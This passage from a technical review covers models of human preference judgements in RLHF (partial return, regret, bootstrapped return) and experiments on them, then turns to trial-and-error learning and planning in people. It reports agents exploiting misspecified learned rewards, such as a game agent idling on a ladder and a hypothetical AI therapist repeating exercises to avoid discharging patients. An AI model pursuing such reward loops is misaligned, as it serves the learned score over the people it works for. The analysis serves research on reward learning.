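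The partial return model can fail this test. Suppose someone can take a safe action, which always gives 0, or a risky one, which is equally likely to win a fixed amount or lose 10. The risky action is better if a win is worth 11, since it then gives 0.5 on average, and worse if a win is worth 9, since it then gives −0.5. In both cases, a viewer who compares partial returns without error will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, so their answers can't show which action is better.

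A viewer who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one if a win is worth 11, even the clip that ends in a loss. If a win is worth 9, they prefer the safe clip to both.

Errors can help the partial return model here, because their frequency depends on the size of the rewards. With β = 1, the viewer would mistakenly choose the safe clip over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. In theory, this difference is enough to tell the two cases apart, but doing so would take a very large number of comparisons and a viewer whose mistakes follow the softmax formula exactly. Knox and colleagues call this kind of reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch".

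The problem can also arise without chance. Suppose one way out of a building takes a single step with a reward of −10, and another takes two steps with equal rewards. The longer way is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, and the shorter way is better if each has a reward of −6. But a viewer who compares single steps by partial return always ranks the −10 step last, so their answers are the same in both cases.

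The partial return model has another problem, which remains even when people make errors. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so the model's predictions don't change. But the optimal policy can change if episodes vary in length. In a maze where each step has a reward of -1, the best policy is to leave as fast as possible. If we add 2 to every reward, each step has a reward of 1 and the best policy is never to leave. The dentist example doesn't have this problem because both options last two days. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem may be one reason researchers often make every episode the same length.

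These results favour regret for finding the best policy in the same environment, but they support it less for finding out what someone wants. If a viewer judges the two evenings by partial return, the 95% preference for the sofa shows that its reward exceeds the dentist's by 3, which the person's own choices couldn't show without a second environment. If the viewer judges by regret, the 88% preference for the dentist adds no information to those choices. Potential shaping doesn't change regret, so the rewards of a person who likes dentists fit these judgements as well as the true rewards do.

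### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with instructions to maximise the van's financial outcome. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the episode. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, while coins added $1 and roadblocks took away $1.

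After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments on a 10 × 10 map. They could choose either segment, answer "same", or answer "can't tell". The researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the analysis. Of 143 participants, they removed 58 for low scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The second exclusion doesn't obviously favour either model, since a collision scores very badly under both, but it means the results describe unusually careful participants.

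The researchers measured fit by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the probability a model assigns to each answer. They adjusted the scale of the rewards on part of the data and measured the loss on the rest. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had a loss of 0.57, so regret described people better.

Neither model predicted individual answers well. A loss of 0.62 corresponds to an average probability of about 54% for the answer the person gave, and a loss of 0.57 to about 56%. One reason is that no model of this form can get a loss below 0.69 on a "same" answer. The researchers also deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so these figures don't measure how much the choice of model would matter for typical pairs.

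A separate test supports the idea that people consider more than a segment's reward. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

A more flexible model fitted better than either of the original two, with a loss of 0.55. It had separate weights for the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. These weights would be −1, 1 and 1 under regret, and 0, 1 and 0 under partial return. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore counted where the van ended up almost as much as what it had collected, but they only partly corrected for where it started, so a van that began next to its destination got some credit for its starting position.

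### Learning policies from the answers

Using regret to learn a reward takes more computation, because the researcher must recompute V and Q for every reward they try. To reduce this work, Knox and colleagues prepared a collection of policies in advance, 70 for the delivery map, and recorded how much of each rewarded feature each policy would collect from each state. For any new reward, they could then estimate the optimal values from the best policy in the collection. They removed policies that were optimal for the true reward, since a researcher wouldn't normally have such a policy.

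The first test used simulated judgements in 100 random grids, and each model learned from judgements that fit its own assumptions. With 30 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy in 83 grids, and the partial return model did so in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. So regret would have an advantage even if people followed whichever model the researcher assumed.

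With the human answers, both models produced near-optimal policies from sets of about 180 preferences or more, although the regret model's policies nearly always earned slightly more. With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model's policies were near-optimal more often.

However, the partial return model needed extra data to do this well. In the first batch of answers, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so the model couldn't learn from the answers whether an extra move was good or bad. Its policies did worse than moving at random. The researchers then collected a second batch to help it, including pairs in which the van finished at different times. This made the final comparison fairer to partial return than ordinary equal-length segments would have.

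It is uncertain how far these results apply to other tasks, because the experiment used one small map with no chance events and a destination in plain view. To calculate either score, the researchers also had to teach participants the rewards. Participants therefore judged behaviour against a goal that someone else had given them, and people may judge differently when the goal is their own.

The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. The researchers designed a task that makes this fairly difficult, since bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is often hard to find. Even so, participants had just practised on the same map. Someone without medical training watching a clip of insulin dosing would have much less idea of what the best doses could achieve.

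### Changing how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's judgements fit a chosen model without changing the rewards, rather than look for the model that best describes people.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the judgements of both groups that saw them moved significantly towards the quantity shown. This can't be a practical method for learning a reward, because calculating either number requires already knowing the reward.

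The second experiment taught people to calculate one of the two scores, with ten people in each group. Both groups' judgements again moved in the intended direction. The learned rewards improved after training in regret but got worse after training in partial return, even though people were following the model more closely. The researchers attribute this to the partial return model's identifiability problems. Getting people to follow a model is therefore not enough if their answers leave out information that the learner needs.

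When the researchers trained people on the delivery task and tested them on a different grid with a spaceship, training in partial return carried over but training in regret didn't. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, so fatigue is a plausible explanation. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained group already fitted the regret model better than the group trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. This agrees with the 2022 result, although the two studies share many researchers and use similar tasks.

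The simplest method was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect, and the effect was small.

A final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that good decisions could have bad results. The researchers also tested a model they call change in expected return, which is partial return plus the value of the last state minus the value of the first. When outcomes don't depend on chance, it equals regret with the sign reversed. Otherwise, a path can score higher through luck. The researchers expected the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move people towards this model, but it did so only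 slightly and moved them significantly towards regret instead. With ten people in each group, the effect may not be reliable, but it does show that the wording of a question can have unintended results.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately collect judgements based on partial return and judgements based on regret. By partial return, winning a lottery is better than losing it, while by regret, buying the ticket was a mistake. A researcher could use both judgements to learn what someone values as well as what they should do.

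### Forecasts in place of optimal behaviour

A viewer who judges by regret has to know what the best possible behaviour would achieve. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people may not know this in complicated environments. In their model, the viewer judges a segment by a form of bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the segment plus the viewer's rough forecast of what the same agent will earn from the last state onward.

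Suppose a beginner at chess reaches a winning position. Under the regret model, the position gets full credit because perfect play would win from there. Under the newer model, it gets less credit if the viewer expects the beginner to lose the advantage.

The viewer's forecast may be wrong, and the error matters most when segments are very short. With longer segments, the viewer sees more of the behaviour and forecasts less of it, but has time for fewer comparisons. Assmus and colleagues derived this trade-off mathematically and found it in simulations of a running robot, where the best segment length increased with the total amount of behaviour the viewer could watch.

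However, all of their tests used simulated preferences. In the robot tests, the simulated viewer's forecast came from the reward the robot went on to collect. When a language model was trained to write less toxic text, a classifier scored each sentence by itself, without any forecast. The algorithm did well in most of these tests, but because the preferences were simulated, the results are not evidence of how people judge behaviour.

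For language models, the choice between partial return and regret often makes no difference. Most RLHF treats a whole reply as a single action and compares two replies to the same prompt, so both segments start in the same state and end the episode. Partial return and regret can differ when people judge part of a conversation or part of a chain of reasoning.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to these cases in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares that with what the writer could have done instead. Two readers may therefore disagree about the same half-finished solution because one expects a better ending. They define regret as V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q is the return expected if the language model that wrote the text continues it, whereas the original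 regret model assumes the best possible continuation.

The resulting training method usually did better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a language model on preferences without first learning a separate reward. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, a small model trained with the new method had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6%, against 23.9% with DPO.

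The results were more mixed against KTO, a method based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people feel losses more strongly than gains. With both model sizes, the regret method scored higher on one test, AlpacaEval 2, and KTO scored higher on another, Arena-Hard. KTO also beat the main regret method on all five mathematics tests with the larger model.

These scores are weak evidence that people judge by regret. Language models judged the general tests, and the preferences used for the mathematics training simply favoured correct over incorrect solutions. A method based on a quite different theory of human judgement did about as well.

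## Expected future reward mistaken for reward

In the delivery experiment, people who compared short clips gave a lot of weight to what they expected to happen after the clip ended. The partial return model has no term for that expectation, so fitting it to their answers mixes some of the expected future reward into the inferred reward. How much harm this does depends on whether people were judging how good the moves were or how promising the resulting position was.

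### Advantage used as reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when people judge by regret but the researcher assumes they judge by partial return. Both models compare segments by adding up a score for each step. The scores that best fit people's answers are rewards if people judge by partial return and advantages if they judge by regret, so in the second case the researcher mistakes advantages for rewards.

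In the dentist example, the scores would be −2 for the sofa and 0 for everything else. Planning with these scores as rewards still favours the dentist by 2, which is correct. Knox and colleagues prove that exact advantages always preserve the optimal policies. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and no action has a positive one, so the highest possible total from any state is zero, and taking the best action every time achieves it. The discount factor makes no difference, because the highest possible future total is always zero.

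The mistaken reward is a shaped version of the true one, with h equal to each state's value. Ng and colleagues singled out this choice of h in 1999 because it makes learning easy by letting an agent find the best action from the immediate reward alone. In 100 simulated grids, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

Like the other shaped rewards, this one fails when the environment changes. If the medicine becomes available, the sofa's score of −2 still includes a toothache that will no longer happen, so an agent using these scores would keep recommending the dentist.

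### Errors that add up in loops

The guarantee applies to exact advantages, but real estimates contain errors. Comparing segments of equal length can't correct one such error, a constant added to every score. In the maze where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0, and walking into a wall has an advantage of −1 because it wastes a step. If every estimate is too high by 1.5, a step towards the exit scores +1.5 and walking into a wall scores +0.5. An agent that maximises its total score will then walk into the wall forever, but one that takes the highest-scoring action in each state will still leave by the shortest route. Knox and colleagues think the scores should be used in this second way if people judge by regret.

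They predicted that the harm from treating the scores as rewards would depend on loops, which are stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. The agent never finishes if any loop has a positive total score, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total, even in tasks where it would do better to continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, the two ways of using the scores led to different performance in only 75, and the prediction was right in 73 of those. The mistake was therefore usually harmless, although these grids had at most ten squares and all the preferences came from the regret model.

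One remedy is to include segments that continue after the episode ends, when nothing happens and the reward is zero. These segments give the scores a fixed zero point. In 30 larger grids, they moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

Knox and colleagues also use advantages to explain an odd feature of chatbot training. Developers collect preferences about replies within conversations, then train the chatbot to maximise the score of each reply as if nothing came after it. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting γ to 0, and it would undervalue a clarifying question that is useful only because it leads to a better answer. Choosing the highest-scoring reply makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation. This would explain why the method works, but it isn't direct evidence that the people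 rating replies think this way.

### Bootstrapped return

The regret model also assumes that people have correct beliefs about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption by scoring segments with bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(last state)

Here V is whatever the viewer expects to follow, even if that expectation is wrong. The similar model from Assmus and colleagues limits how wrong the expectation can be, but this one doesn't.

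The main example is a grid that may or may not wrap around. In a simple version, a robot stands on the second of seven squares in a row, and there is treasure on the seventh. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the treasure gives a reward of 10. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, and the other shows it taking two steps right.

| Viewer's belief | One step left | Two steps right | Preferred clip |
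|---|---|---|---|
| The left end is a wall | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | Right |
| The row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | Left |

Someone who thinks the row wraps around expects the robot to leave at the left end and reappear on the square with the treasure. Both viewers want the same thing but prefer different clips. The partial return model predicts that both will prefer the clip with one step to the left, because one step incurs a smaller penalty than two. If the left end is a wall, a researcher who uses the regret model and assumes that the viewer knows this will infer that something on the left is valuable.

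Marklund and Van Roy justify bootstrapped return with two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between whole futures, including futures that involve chance. The second is that the person imagines events continuing under some policy and set of transition probabilities, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after the first to the one they imagine after the second. The imagined future can be unrealistic, but its long-run pattern must not depend on where it starts.

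Their alignment theorem has two parts. If the axioms hold, there is a reward r and a forecast V whose bootstrapped returns reproduce all the person's preferences between clips. For any such r and V, r alone represents the person's preferences between whole futures. False beliefs therefore end up in V, except for a constant added to r, which doesn't change these preferences. Reward and forecast can be separated because some pairs of clips end in the same state. The forecasts for such a pair are identical and cancel out, so only the rewards can explain the person's preference.

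The condition on the long run is fairly restrictive. It excludes anyone who believes a single mistake could leave them permanently worse off, and that belief is a common reason for disliking a risky clip.

### A false belief about toothache

Suppose a viewer thinks the chance of toothache after an evening on the sofa is one in five, when it is actually certain. They expect an average reward of −1 the next day, so the sofa is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to them and the dentist is worth −2. If the clips end at bedtime, they pick the sofa 88% of the time.

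An observer who knows the other three rewards and assumes that the viewer's beliefs are correct will infer a toothache reward of −1 instead of −5, since −1 is the value that puts the sofa ahead by 2. An agent that acts on this inference will recommend the sofa even though it has the correct probability of toothache, because it underestimates how much the person minds toothache.

Longer clips can correct the mistake. If both clips include the next day, the viewer sees the toothache instead of guessing whether it will happen. The totals are then −4 for the sofa and −2 for the dentist, so the viewer prefers the dentist 88% of the time, and the researcher can infer the correct reward of −5 for the toothache. From the shorter clips, the researcher can then infer that the viewer expected only −1 to follow the sofa. Since −1 is a fifth of −5, the viewer must have believed the chance of a toothache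 was one in five.

This works because the viewer judges an outcome they didn't expect. A record of the person's own evenings contains no such judgement, so Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may need weaker assumptions when learning from comparisons than when using IRL to learn from actions.

A test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. But when the two clips in each pair ended on different squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, about eight times as many as the delivery experiment collected. Larger forecasts slowed learning further, while pairs whose clips ended on the same square sped it up.

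### When the researcher assumes the wrong model

Marklund and Van Roy also examined how the person's way of judging and the researcher's assumptions affect whether a researcher with unlimited data would find a reward that matches the person's preferences.

| How the person judges | Researcher assumes partial return | Researcher assumes regret | Researcher assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
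| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. If the person judges by bootstrapped return but the researcher assumes partial return, the inferred reward depends on which clips the researcher pairs. For example, the researcher will infer a higher reward for an action whose true reward is 0 than for one whose true reward is 0.5 if the first usually appears in clips that end in states with high V.

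But bootstrapped return doesn't help when someone judges by regret and has false beliefs. People in the delivery experiment fell between the two models because they corrected only partly for where the van started. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the first state, which would cover both models when outcomes don't depend on chance.

### Means treated as ends

A terminal goal is something a person wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something they want because it leads to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when a learned reward mixes the two. By their definition, a learned reward conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

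(1 − w)r + wV

for some w above 0 and no greater than 1. They call w the degree of conflation. Their tasks never end, so V is measured relative to the best policy's average reward per step.

A problem with three states shows how serious this mistake can be. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal and collect a large reward M. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

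With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the numbers are as follows, taking the common state's value as zero:

| State | Reward | Value | Learned reward at w = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Under the true reward, the best policy is to keep making round trips, which take 17 steps on average and earn 19, or about 1.1 per step. Under the learned reward, the same trip earns about 1.3 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.7. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result. The terminal goal still has by far the largest learned reward, but the agent can collect it only once per trip, while staying at the instrumental goal earns the smaller reward at every step.

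The agent would still behave correctly at w = 10%, because the threshold in this case is about 13%. Whether 13% counts as "slight" conflation is debatable, but the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it falls as the terminal goal becomes more valuable and harder to get back to. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, it is 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

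### How value gets into a learned reward

A second theorem shows that ordinary reward learning can conflate expected future reward with reward completely. It assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return while the researcher's model uses partial return, that rewards depend only on the state, and that each comparison shows two single transitions from the same state. Both clips then include the same starting reward, so the viewer's preference depends only on the values of the two end states. The researcher's model doesn't include values, so the researcher attributes the whole difference to those states' rewards. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others, the learned reward equals the value function V plus a constant.

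In the three-state problem, the agent would then earn 16.8 per step if it stayed at the instrumental goal and about 2.1 per step if it made round trips. With ε = 1/15, this failure occurs for any M above about 1.08, so the terminal goal doesn't need to be especially valuable. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

Treating advantages as rewards doesn't create this trap. Staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −2.1 every time, because the state's value is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. These additions and subtractions cancel in any loop.

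If people correct only partly for the starting state, as they did in the delivery experiment, the values don't cancel completely. The fitted weights were 0.94 for the last state and −0.53 for the first, which leaves 0.41 of the value at each step of a loop. If people judged single moves in the three-state problem with the same weights, this would be equivalent to 29% conflation, well above the 13% threshold. This calculation is rough because the weights come from three-move clips in a different task, but it suggests that the trap could appear even if people partly correct for the starting state.

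### Where the conditions hold

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make the three-state problem sensitive. Some states have a high reward but can't be visited often, and other states have a high value and a reward well below average but can be visited often. They haven't proved that the same failure occurs in other environments with these properties.

The dentist example lacks the second property because neither day can be repeated. Treating value as reward would make a visit to the dentist look pleasant, but it couldn't make anyone stay there indefinitely. A robot rewarded for running forwards lacks the first property because it can earn a high reward at every step.

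These two properties make a task vulnerable to failure but don't guarantee it. The delivery task has both, since reaching the destination ends the episode and the van can drive back and forth beside it for $1 a move. The partial return model still learned near-optimal policies from enough human answers, once these included answers about pairs in which the van finished at different times.

Clearer evidence of the failure comes from video games. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high there because the key was close, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

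Human feedback other than clip comparisons can also have this effect. According to Marklund and colleagues, Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people often give feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one. Treating that feedback as immediate reward can teach an agent to stay in states that give no reward.

Marklund and colleagues' more practical examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from professional transcripts that it is good for a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. Since a cured patient would leave, the AI could get more reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by moving on to longer ones. A provider would probably notice and fix this problem, but the AI might then pursue another instrumental goal instead.

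Developers of language-model agents have to choose between value and advantage when they reward individual steps. *AgentPRM* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must visit a login page before it can post a comment. The agent seems able to reload the login page as often as it likes, but it finishes the task when it posts the comment. A reward based only on the chance of eventual success could therefore give the agent credit each time it reloads the page. *AgentPRM* trains its step rewards to reflect both this chance, which it calls promise, and the advantage of each action, which it calls progress.

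*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for using advantages because action values mix the quality of a step with the quality of the position before it. The paper measures advantages under a separate "prover" policy, which need not be optimal. Marklund and Van Roy's results suggest that a non-optimal prover needn't be a problem, because exact advantages under a non-optimal policy also preserve preferences between policies, provided the transition probabilities are right.

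### What people expect of the agent

A viewer's forecast also depends on who they think will act after the clip ends, as with the beginner who reaches a winning position at chess. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), like the work of Kim and colleagues, defines regret using the policy that produced the clip, and it warns that treating such clips as optimal worsens learning.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge actions by how they expect the agent to behave after training. In one example, a risky action leads to a state where the agent can either win or lose. Preferring the risky action makes sense for a capable agent, but if the trained agent loses from that state more than half the time, it would have been better to teach it the safe action.

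The viewer beliefs that lead to the best trained policy depend on what the agent can learn. With unlimited error-free preferences and an agent that can learn any policy, viewers should assume optimal behaviour. Otherwise, they may do better to allow for the agent's limitations. Dandekar and colleagues analyse a simplified case with error-free preferences over single steps. They prove that if a viewer's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 could reduce expected return by up to 10.

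They tested the idea in a simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent had some probability of acting at random and the viewer held a belief about that probability. When the agent never acted at random, correct beliefs gave an average return of 7.9, while the best of the incorrect beliefs gave 3.5. Correct beliefs also did best when the agent acted at random 30% or 50% of the time, though by smaller margins. But when it did so 10% of the time, viewers who assumed it never did produced a better policy than viewers with the correct belief, with an average return of 3.1 against 1.5.

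Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people's preferences. One group watched a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

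People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would give the more cautious answers about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

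The crash video may have changed what people expected of the car, but it may also have made them value safety more in any car. To check that beliefs had changed, the researchers asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, then used GPT-4 to rate how safe the car's driving sounded from their answers. The ratings were lower for the group that saw the crash. This suggests that the group thought less of the car, but a stronger general concern about safety could also have lowered the ratings.

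Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing viewers representative clips of the agent's current behaviour before asking for preferences, and repeating this as training changes the agent. They warn that selecting clips to hide the agent's failures would manipulate people's answers. They haven't yet tested whether this approach produces better agents when real people supply all the preferences.

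## Trial-and-error learning and planning in people

The viewers in the previous section judged clips partly by what they expected to happen afterwards. Psychologists describe two ways in which people form and act on such expectations. In model-free learning, people repeat actions that have led to reward before. They keep a running estimate of how good each action is, without representing its consequences. In model-based planning, they use their beliefs about the world to work out the consequences of each action before choosing. In both names, "model" refers to the person's own picture of the world, not the researcher's.

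Model-free learning is an accumulation model of choice, and model-based planning is a planning model. Both can reach the same optimal policy, but they do so differently and respond differently when the environment changes.

### Learning about the dentist by trial and error

Q-learning is a standard model-free algorithm. The learner keeps an estimate of Q for each action and corrects it after every step:

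new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α[r + γV(s′) − old Q(s, a)]

V(s′) is the learner's current estimate of the best action's value in the next state. The bracket is the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and the learning rate α sets how much the learner changes their estimate in response. The formula resembles Bellman's equation, but the learner doesn't need transition probabilities because they use whichever next state occurred. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) uses a close relative of this rule to model people in experiments.

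Suppose the dentist problem repeats, with a new bad tooth each time. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and rewards are not discounted. The person always takes the action with the higher estimate and tries the dentist first.

| Evening | Sofa estimate | Dentist estimate | Choice | New estimate for that choice | Toothache estimate after next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Dentist | −1 | 0 |
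| 2 | 0 | −1 | Sofa | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | Sofa | −0.5 | −3.75 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1 | Sofa | −1.63 | −4.38 |
| 5 | −1.63 | −1 | Dentist | −1.5 | −4.38 |
| 6 | −1.63 | −1.5 | Dentist | −1.75 | −4.38 |
| 7 | −1.63 | −1.75 | Sofa | −2.5 | −4.69 |
| 8 | −2.5 | −1.75 | Dentist | −1.88 | −4.69 |

On evening 3, the person has just had a day of toothache, yet their estimate for the sofa is higher than ever. They updated it on evening 2, when they still expected nothing bad to follow: 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. The toothache lowered only the estimate for the toothache day. That lower estimate reduces the sofa's estimate the next time they stay in: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2.5 − 0.5) = −0.5.

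The estimate for the dentist falls towards its true value of −2, and by evening 7 it is below the estimate for the sofa, which is still too high. One more bad day lowers the sofa's estimate to −2.5. The estimate for the dentist can never fall below −2, so from then on the person goes to the dentist every time. They have found the optimal policy, but because they never stay in again, they go on believing the sofa is worth −2.5 when it is worth −4.

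Someone who plans would learn faster. After the first toothache, they could work out that the dentist is better, so they would stay in once instead of four times. But quick learning doesn't prove that someone is planning. A model-free learner who waits until the end of the next day and updates the sofa's estimate using the whole outcome also never chooses the sofa again, because the estimate falls straight to −2 after one bad experience.

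The example of the medicine distinguishes the two processes more clearly. Someone who plans can stay in as soon as they hear that the medicine prevents toothache. The model-free learner has estimates of −2.5 for the sofa and about −2 for the dentist, and hearing about the medicine changes neither. The learner would have to stay in once, perhaps by accident, to discover that the sofa is now the better choice.

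### Matching and melioration

Psychologists studying how animals divide their time between sources of food found a regularity called the matching law. If B is how often the animal chooses an option and R is how much reward it has obtained from that option, then

B₁ / B₂ = R₁ / R₂

An option that has supplied three quarters of the rewards therefore gets three quarters of the choices. Real behaviour is often slightly less sensitive to rewards than this. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026), which applies the law to how people divide their social time, gives a typical exponent of about 0.8 on the reward ratio for animals. With that exponent, an option that supplies four times as much reward as another gets about three times as many choices.

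*When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* explains that matching means every option in regular use gives the same average reward per choice. If the rewards are fixed, someone who always takes the best option satisfies the matching law trivially. Matching and maximising differ when a choice changes the rewards that the options give later.

Melioration, a proposed explanation for matching, is a process in which people or animals shift towards whichever option currently has the higher rate of reward. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives William Vaughan and Richard Herrnstein's formal version, in which the share of choices going to option 1 changes at a rate f(v₁ − v₂). Here v₁ and v₂ are the two options' recent rates of reward, and f is an increasing function that equals zero when those rates are equal, so the shifting stops at that point.

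*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the problem using the example of a person who can eat free caviar or free hamburgers. The more caviar they have eaten recently, the less they enjoy it. To get the most pleasure overall, they should ration the caviar so that it stays special. A meliorator instead keeps eating caviar until they enjoy it no more than a hamburger.

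### A choice between two waits

In 1986, Herrnstein and others tested melioration in people. Participants earned two cents each time they pressed one of two keys, then had to wait before they could press again. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew as the share of key 1 presses among the last ten choices increased. Each press of key 1 saved two seconds immediately and added more than that to the next ten waits combined.

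Participants had 100 practice choices and then ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The best strategy was to press key 2 every time except for the last few presses. Someone who always pressed key 1 would earn only 67% as much. None of the 17 participants found the best strategy, and all but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% of them pressed key 1 at least nine times in ten.

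In an MDP of this task, the state has to include the last ten choices. If someone leaves them out, the two keys seem to lead to the same situation and differ only in the wait itself. We would expect melioration from a person who learns or plans with too simple a description of the state.

The 1993 experiments support this explanation. People took the shorter wait about 85% of the time when the waits depended on the last ten choices, but 46% of the time when the waits depended on the last three. People also did much better when the keys changed the value of each coin instead of the wait, perhaps because they could read the value on the screen but had to estimate the time.

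Another experiment compared people given different hints or none, with 12 people in each group. Without a hint, they took the shorter wait on 86% of choices in the last third of the session. A vague hint that repeated choices could affect the speed of both options reduced this to 73%. A hint that explained which option slowed both down reduced it to 40%, but only three people in that group came close to the best strategy.

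Some people who ignored the explicit hint said they didn't believe it, or their own experience had made them doubt it. People given the vague hint also took the shorter wait more often as the session went on, so experience led them away from the better strategy. Yet many who took the shorter wait nearly every time could state this as their rule, so they were deliberately following a strategy based on a false picture of the task. Herrnstein and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the hint results reflected a failure of understanding or the pull of the immediate reward.

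Outside such traps, people can meliorate and lose very little reward. *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024) calculated that, on average across a range of choice situations, a single round of matching earns about 90% of the possible maximum and repeated matching earns about 92%. Herrnstein's task is unusual because the action with the better immediate result is always worse in the long run. This makes the task useful for exposing melioration, but it gives little evidence of how often melioration causes harm.

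### The two-step task

The key-pressing task shows that people often fail to maximise, but it doesn't measure how much they plan. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the best-known task for measuring this in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols. One symbol leads to the first of two coloured screens 70% of the time and to the second 30%, and the other symbol does the reverse. On that screen, the person chooses again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

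Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose someone picks symbol A, lands on the screen that usually follows symbol B, and wins. A model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to pick it again. Someone who plans realises that B is the better way back to the winning screen. If the win raises the planner's estimate of that screen's value by 0.2, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the planner becomes more likely to switch to B.

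| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats more | Repeats more |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats more | Switches more |
| Common transition, no win | Switches more | Switches more |
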